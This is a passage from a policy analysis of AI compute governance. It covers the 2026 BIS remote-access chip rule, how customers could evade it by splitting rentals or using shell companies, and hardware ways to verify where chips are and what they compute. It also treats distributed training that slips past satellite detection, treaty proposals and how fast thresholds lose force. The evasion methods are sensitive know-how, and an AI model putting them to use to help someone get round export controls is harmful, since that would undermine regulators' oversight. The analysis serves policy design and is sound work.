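BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond by restricting their exports to the United States or requiring licences for more of the chips they buy. Egan and Heim had hoped governments would adopt matching rules by agreement.

#### The end of the Diffusion Rule, and what comes next

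The new rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including one of its licensing exemptions. That exemption let a supplier send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold, although the old limit counted shipments in a year and the new one counts the compute a data centre provides.

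A separate part of the rule makes it harder for foreign chip factories and packaging companies to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not an advanced AI chip.

BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, with public consultation afterwards. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. Shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS now has to interpret and enforce the threshold. Stan quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

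The early effects seem large. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have paused related loans. These are one firm's figures from the first two weeks, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once licences arrive.

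### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With the newer B200, at about 40,000 each, 300 chips are enough. That is slightly more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

At 40% of peak speed, each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the whole group performs:

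760 × (3.96 × 10^14) × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A customer would need about 3,250 H100s to reach 10^25 in the same time. With 760, reaching it would take almost 13 months, and repeating Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take about four years.

The EU's threshold is based on the total operations that go into a model, however long they take, while BIS's is based on how much computing power is available at once. BIS therefore treats a customer that rents 760 H100s for an afternoon like one that keeps them all year. Providers can apply BIS's threshold much more easily, because they can count chips when they sign the contract and don't have to predict how long the customer will stay.

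760 H100s are very few by the standards of the largest American developers (OpenAI had over 2,000 times as many in December 2025), but they are enough to train a good model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. 760 chips would take about five months to provide that many hours. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover serious training by a company with efficient methods, as well as a good deal of experimenting and customer service. It could also affect many businesses that merely use AI heavily. At $2 per chip-hour, three months on 760 H100s would cost about $3.3 million, which a medium-sized company could afford.

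### Getting around the checks

A customer can stay below the threshold by splitting its order. Three accounts of 700 H100s each are below it, but together they come to 33 million TPP. If one provider holds all three, it has a fair chance of noticing, because the accounts may share a payer or an engineer, and chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly. Splitting is much harder to notice when the accounts are with different providers. Five unconnected companies could each rent 700 H100s to the same customer without exceeding the threshold, and the customer would have enough compute to pass 10^25 FLOP in 84 days.

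Training one model on chips at five sites is awkward, though developers are getting better at it. A customer can, however, run its chatbot or smaller experiments at separate sites with no loss. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad, and small, unlinked sites would work well for running them.

Banks face the same trick when customers split a cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. US law makes this a crime and requires banks to send their reports to one place. A compute rule could do the same, with a central register where providers record large rentals by the customer's ultimate owner. The November rule has no such register, and without one only the customer knows the total amount rented.

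Customers can use shell companies to get past checks that stop at the first owner. They can also split ownership to stay below a fixed percentage. Under a 25% test, a company owned by five people with 20% each has no owner to declare, although the bank rules would still require it to name whoever runs it. BIS's headquarters test has no percentage threshold, but a company could move its headquarters to another country or give control to a friendly foreigner. Providers can look for other signs, such as a company founded last month, with no product and no staff, that wants to spend several million dollars on chips. But they may not look hard enough, since they lose the business if they find something.

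Resale can add more companies between the chip exporter and the user. In guidance on data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognises that one party may own the building, another guard it, a third own the chips and a fourth run the digital security, while somebody else uses the compute. The chip exporter may know only one of them. The November rule addresses this by covering "direct or indirect access" and applying the export rules' broad definition of knowledge. Each company will probably demand written assurances from the next one in the chain. These make it easier to assign blame later, but their reliability depends on the last company's checks.

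The largest gap may be in the United States. Like the older export rules, the new rule does not cover domestic sales, so it probably does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to find out who the customer was.

### Legal objections

The most serious legal doubt is whether BIS has authority over a service. BIS based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). That law covers the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, and BIS had twice advised that it fell outside the export rules. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would have added remote access to the 2018 law, but the Senate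 never voted on it. A cloud company could argue that Congress considered giving BIS this power but did not.

The government can answer that it is licensing chips, not services, and that it has long considered a product's intended use, for instance when a machine tool might go to a missile factory. This answer is strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that arrived years ago, because nothing moves when a data centre in Malaysia signs up a new customer. For those chips, BIS relies on a definition in its regulations that counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. If an existing customer stays, neither the use nor the user has changed, which may be why BIS threatens future restrictions instead of a fine in the 90-day provision. BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Companies that relied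 on the old advisory opinions would have a sympathetic case if BIS tried to punish them for what they did before November.

A scheme that requires providers to report customers raises greater privacy concerns than the November rule. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public to hand customer records to the government without legal process. Congress could create an exception, and past rulings on bank records suggest that the courts would accept one. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory record-keeping by banks in 1974, and ruled two years later that customers have no constitutional right to keep those records from the government. The Court has since become more protective of digital data, and in 2018 it required a warrant for records of a phone's movements. But a company's name and the number of chips it rents reveal far less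 about anyone's private life. A law that required providers to inspect customers' data itself would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

Foreign providers may have to give an American supplier the names of their customers' owners, but local data-protection law may limit this. They can ask for the customer's consent in the contract, or let an independent auditor check the names and tell the supplier only whether the customer passed.

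Developers also worry about trade secrets, because a competitor can infer from the size and timing of a rental when the next model is coming. Checks by the provider add little to this risk, since the provider already has these figures from its bills. Some providers are also rivals, as Google is to Anthropic, but a developer accepts that risk when it signs the contract. A report to the government creates a new copy that somebody could steal or leak. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the government could reduce the damage from a leak by asking for less detail. If a report said only that a customer had rented between 5,000 and 10,000 H100s, officials could still decide whether to ask questions, and a competitor would learn much less than from the exact number and the start date.

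## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

Export licences and customer checks rely heavily on paperwork. Compute thresholds rely on totals reported by developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check those totals. An inspector would have to find out where the chips are and then what they are computing, and the second task is much harder.

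The same study rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. "Deployable" mechanisms already exist, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science. The rest still need research or are only ideas. The ratings come from published work, not from new tests. The table lists the ratings for the main methods, with rough costs.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Readiness in 2026 |
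|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Record-keeping by makers and owners | Near-term |
| Satellite images and power data | That a large site exists | Images and analysts | Deployable for coarse detection |
| Inspection | Which chips are at a site that day | Skilled staff | Deployable |
| Signal-delay check | That a chip is within some distance of a server | Under $1 million for a network of servers | Near-term |
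| Provider's logs | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Little, since providers keep them for billing | Deployable |
| Network and power monitoring | Roughly what kind of job is running | Meters and analysis at every site | Deployable if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Re-running training steps | That a developer's account of a training run is true | Storage and a little compute | Needs research |
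| On-chip metering | How much computation a chip has done | Years of chip design | Needs research |

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that nobody uses the monitored chips to break the rules.

A chip registry gives each new chip an identity at the factory and requires every owner to report when they sell, move or scrap it. Smugglers can swap labels, so researchers are studying ways to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so a registry could begin at a handful of factories. But an owner can sell a chip and still report having it, so someone has to visit the site to check.

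Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which known companies own 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. China accounts for another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

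Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The 10,000-chip detection limit is based mainly on that one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

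Electricity records have a similar limit. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A utility would notice a new 10-megawatt customer, but could not tell from the load alone that it was training AI. A 0.1-megawatt site would be hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records.

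These limits are high compared with existing compute thresholds. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A site a tenth as large, which satellites would probably miss, would take less than ten months. If the owner deliberately hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection.

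Inspectors need no new technology to count chips and compare serial numbers with a registry. The main weakness is advance warning, because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to fill empty racks or move undeclared ones out. Arms-control treaties limit such warning by providing for "challenge" inspections at short notice.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Signal-delay checks can also provide evidence of a chip's location between inspections. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, this time limits how far away the chip can be.

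Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and back, so the chip can be at most this far away:

300 km per millisecond × 4 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because even light travelling in a straight line would take more than 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. The real delay would be longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum and cables don't run in a straight line.

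A fast answer proves the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean the network is busy. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. An owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so the main way to cheat is to extract the chip's key and let another device near the landmark answer for it. The check also does not show who is using the chip, so H100s in Malaysia will pass even if the company in Shenzhen is renting them.

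*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate by researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains protected hardware that could sign the answers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check of this kind on exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm this, or when they had evidence of tampering. The department could demand stronger mechanisms later, but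 it would have two years to study them and two more to act, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment.

The mechanism could be periodic audits at the customer's site instead of a location signal, and the text does not require those audits to be unannounced. If Commerce chose only scheduled audits, the law would add little to the end-use checks that BIS already makes.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text five days later, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that the text includes all three bills. The House could vote that same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US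 House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The defence bill would also direct Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would resolve much of the doubt about BIS's authority over cloud services.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster is probably right that Nvidia could implement a basic delay check, which needs little beyond firmware and servers. A check that could also withstand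 tampering by an owner with a well-equipped laboratory would be much harder to build.

### Checking what the chips compute

A cloud provider's logs are enough to check a developer's stated total computing use, but a company that owns its data centre writes its own logs, so inspectors may not be able to rely on them. Inspectors can attach their own meters to the power supply and network cables, and classify jobs from the readings as a cloud provider would. Such classifiers have recognised training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

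Meters cannot show whether a training run is the one the developer declared. A scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, would test this by repeating small parts of the run:

1. During training, firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
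2. The developer keeps full snapshots of the model and a record of the text it trained on between them.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to match their hashes to a declared run.
4. They start from one snapshot, repeat the training steps up to the next and compare the results. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspectors have to allow a small error.

Sampling keeps the number of chips manageable. Suppose a developer with 20,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 5%, for an undeclared run. If inspectors check 60 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is:

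1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

This check assumes the hashes on those chips are genuine and still available. A developer could try to corrupt the firmware, invent a training record that passes the test, or use chips the inspectors do not know about. Storing the snapshots is affordable, since one snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the inspectors would be handling the developer's weights and training data. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a computation is correct without revealing it, but these take far too much compute for a large training run. Shavit suggests that both sides repeat the steps on a neutral cluster they both trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no provably secure and efficient version of the scheme exists yet.

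### Controls inside the chip

Engineers have proposed three ways for a chip to count its own operations. The quickest would use counters already on the H100, but Nvidia built those for debugging and an owner can reach them through the firmware. James Petrie, a researcher, has designed security blocks of about 40,000 transistors, each of which would disable part of the chip unless it received a fresh signed licence. Ten thousand blocks would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A third design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a sealed case and routes all the chip's data through that processor, which erases its keys if someone opens the case. One sealed case is easier to protect than 10,000 exposed blocks, but nobody has published how much the FlexHEG design would slow the chip down.

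None of these exists as a working product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. A programme that started now would take effect between about 2032 and 2034. The study warns that by then other countries may be making their own advanced chips without the controls.

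How secure the controls must be depends on who attacks them. A company that wants to avoid fees will mostly look for flaws in the software, and signed firmware can largely prevent such attacks. A well-funded criminal group could also extract keys by measuring the chip's power use or disturbing its voltage. A government laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. It would gain more by inserting a flaw during design or manufacturing, because every chip would then have it. The study concludes that the controls don't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking them costs more than complying or leaves traces an inspector can find.

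Security specialists object that these controls create new dangers for honest owners. Anyone who stole the licensing keys could shut down chips in banks and hospitals around the world. Such features are also difficult to secure. For example, researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors.

Governments that import chips also object that a remote off-switch would give Washington power over their data centres, because American companies design most AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the H20. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). FlexHEG's designers accept that states would see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty. They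 suggest requiring several governments to approve certain operations, but nobody has worked out the details.

Both objections are much weaker against a location check that only reports where a chip is. Neither a thief nor a foreign government could use it to stop a chip, although it would reveal where a customer keeps its hardware. A government that wants results this decade should therefore probably start with location checks and keep off-switches at the research stage.

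### Training on many small sites

Satellites can find large training runs because developers usually keep the chips together so the chips can exchange results at every step. A newer method called DiLoCo greatly reduces this communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the text for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue.

Developers can also compress the changes to the model that sites send each other. For a model with 160 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is 320 gigabytes and would take about seven hours over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. Compressed 150-fold, it would take about three minutes. A developer could therefore train a large model across dozens of ordinary buildings, each too small to be spotted by satellite.

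Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated what this would cost. Rahman used the strictest treaty proposal in the literature, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A single site of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would need about five years to reach that training threshold. Rahman imagines a developer that links many such sites over 100-megabit connections while the authorities search for it with satellites, power data and inspections.

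The developer has 740 days for the run. Nobody would plan a run that long today, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible run is about four and a half months under current conditions, and two years if a treaty had slowed progress.

Splitting up the chips wastes compute, mainly because averaging many separately trained copies gives a worse result than training one. Each site also has limited memory, so the model may be too small to make good use of all the training. The cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP is with 34 sites, each with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Assuming 40% of their 8-bit peak, which reproduces Rahman's total, the calculation is:

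544 chips × (7.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (6.4 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP performed

2.8 × 10^25 × 0.37 (loss from splitting) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25

1.0 × 10^25 × 0.625 (loss from a model that is too small) ≈ 6.4 × 10^24

| Compute after splitting losses | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Well-designed central run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
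| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed runs could match current frontier models. This is doubtful for the largest ones, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about 45 times the bottom figure in the last column, but more plausible for models that need much less compute, like most of Anthropic's. Distributed training is a serious problem for a treaty that bans training above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because many companies and even some criminal groups could afford $31 million. It matters less for the EU and California thresholds today. Neither law requires anyone to register clusters, so a developer that meant to break the law could simply fail to report.

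The estimates become less certain as the runs grow. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman derived the efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good text and that all sites finish each round together. But Covenant-72B compressed its data much better than the first version of Rahman's model had assumed, and a run of only six months would still pass the thresholds.

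Rahman advises against two obvious countermeasures. Slowing everyone's internet connection would do enormous harm to ordinary users. Monitoring traffic would achieve little, because each site needs less than 40 megabits a second and can disguise the pattern. The study recommends four others:

- **A chip registry with location checks.** Distributed training needs more chips than central training, so a developer has more purchases to hide. If many chips stopped reporting their location, that would itself be a warning. But the checks need suitable firmware, which many older chips lack.
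- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** Hundreds of sites need many installers and technicians, and any of them could talk. The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would do the same for chip exports.
- **A limit on memory as well as speed.** Fifty older A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so they can train a larger model. Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. (One passage says 4,000, which a drafter would need to settle.) This would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require about five times as many sites for the same quality.
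- **Inspections at short notice.** Evidence at one site could expose the others. The inspectors should visit several sites at once, because the newest methods keep working when a few sites drop out.

Whistleblowing works well against companies but poorly against governments, whose staff face prison or worse for speaking out. Rahman rates the registry, the memory limit and inspections as only moderately effective against a state.

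### What a treaty would add

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four concentrate on verification and do not specify thresholds. The other four are Scher's, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and the "Compute Pause Button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The table converts limits on speed into the equivalent number of H100 chips running at their peak 16-bit speed.

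| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training) | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

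The proposals' thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand. Satellites reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, so they could help enforce Aguirre's proposed ban on clusters, but could barely help with Miotti's. All three limits for licensing or monitoring are far below what satellites can detect, so inspectors would depend on registries, informants and honest declarations.

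The eight proposals cover monitoring declared chips in more detail than finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however low the threshold is, and can cut its power as a last resort. They can also track new chips from the factory. But as the threshold falls, the sites they need to find become smaller and more numerous. If tracking new chips worked, finding hidden ones would mainly be a problem at the start, when each country declared the chips it already had. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law, cost or politics.

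A national regulator can send inspectors to a company and take it to court. Under a treaty, the government itself may break the rules, and its own regulator might help to hide it. The parties would therefore need inspectors from the other side or from an international body, with a right to enter undeclared sites. They would have to agree on equipment that neither side could have rigged, ways to check a training run without seeing the model, who decides whether a violation has occurred, and what happens if one has. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these questions to future work. A developer could also rent or build computing capacity in a country outside the treaty, unless the members controlled exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

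### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material, compares them with what its inspectors find and uses seals and cameras between visits. A chip registry with inspections would work much the same way. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year each. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so such arrangements last only as long as both governments want them.

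The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker in other respects. Few businesses need highly enriched uranium, but millions of AI chips do ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones on the same machines. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces, whereas a finished computation leaves no such trace on the chip. The IAEA also cannot shut down a reactor remotely, and states might never have accepted its inspectors if it could.

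The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure that has barely changed in decades. The compute needed for a dangerous model, by contrast, falls as methods improve, so a treaty on compute would need a way to lower its thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than any earlier model. Each reduction would bring smaller sites under the treaty, which inspectors would find harder to detect.

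## Judging how long a compute control will hold

A treaty panel that lowers its thresholds, or a legislature that reviews them every year, needs to know how fast they go out of date. A compute control stops working once the people it targets can get the same capability another way. They may need less compute than before, find cheaper chips, or copy a model someone else trained. Officials can roughly estimate how long each route will take, and the control will last only as long as the quickest one takes.

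### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers track it by fixing a level of performance and comparing the training compute needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

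Language models are harder to compare over time because the tests wear out. An old model scores zero on a hard mathematics test and a new one gets nearly everything right on an easy test, so neither test can compare the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, S:

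score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the researchers could also compare models that had no test in common.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

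C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same methods. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

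e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama families give yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no gain to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they estimated a gain of about ninefold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

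The formula also assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which the researchers could not check. Test scores depend partly on how much compute a model uses to answer, so some of the sixfold gain may come from models using more compute at that stage rather than from more efficient training.

### How fast a threshold decays

At a sixfold gain, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take:

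10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years

The requirement falls tenfold in ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table shows how much that time depends on the rate. The 2.8-fold figure comes from an earlier study by Anson Ho and other colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

| Yearly gain | Basis | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after one year | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
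|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| 2.8-fold | Language models, 2024 study | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 6-fold | Language models, 2025 central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | Language models with the best methods | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |

The same arithmetic gives the life of a particular threshold:

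years = ln(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could train an equally capable model below each of the following thresholds after:

| Threshold | At 2.8-fold a year | At 6-fold | At 9-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 26 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 53 months | 30 months | 25 months |
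| 10^24 FLOP (Scher's proposed treaty) | 80 months | 46 months | 37 months |

These times apply to a developer that knows the best methods. Leading companies keep theirs secret, so most others will take longer.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The 10^26 threshold may already be obsolete for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 Claude models took less compute than that to train. Commenters on backslashN's post note that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a compute-heavy later stage of training.

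Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. A control on a company's total compute should therefore last longer than a control on single training runs. Nobody has shown that a company with a hundredth of Anthropic's compute could have discovered the same methods.

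Anthropic did not publish the total for any particular model, and it has a stake in the debate because it has called since June for a threshold of 10^25. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed in 2026 have since cut the requirement to about a third. If he is right, matching Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 FLOP.

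### Copying a stronger model

The sixfold estimate leaves out distilled models because their abilities come partly from compute that someone else used. A developer with access to a stronger model can therefore progress faster than the decay table implies.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Suppose each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the model used 400 billion parameters for each token. Producing them all would have taken:

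2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.3% of the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines count this compute, but not the far larger amount that trained the original model. Distillation has limits. The imitator needs a decent base model of its own, and its copy is usually weaker than the original. The original model's developer can also slow distillation by checking who its customers are, which no compute threshold requires.

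### Post-training and longer thinking

OpenAI's models show how much capability a developer can add after pretraining, the first stage of training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. Yet *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds with the method of Ho and colleagues. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

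The formula from Ho and colleagues can turn such a gain into compute. They put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1, at its highest setting, at 2.28, so matching the improvement by scaling up training alone would have taken:

e^((2.28 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21 times as much compute

The values of k from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 give an answer of about 13 or 70. Developers include reinforcement learning in the totals they report, but readers cannot tell from those totals how much capability it added.

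Part of o1's advantage comes from thinking longer before it answers, which the thresholds do not cover. A regulator could not easily fix this by measuring inference too, because even long attempts at hard problems use little compute compared with training. A model with 400 billion active parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so an attempt that runs to 10 million tokens uses about 8 × 10^18 operations. A thousand such attempts use less than a thousandth of the EU's training threshold. The hardware for this is also spreading fast. By Li's index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

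Rules for inference would have to work through the companies that host models. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what a running model does, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none of the 20 was adequate against a well-equipped state running the model on its own machines, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the restrictions built into it.

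### Downloading the weights

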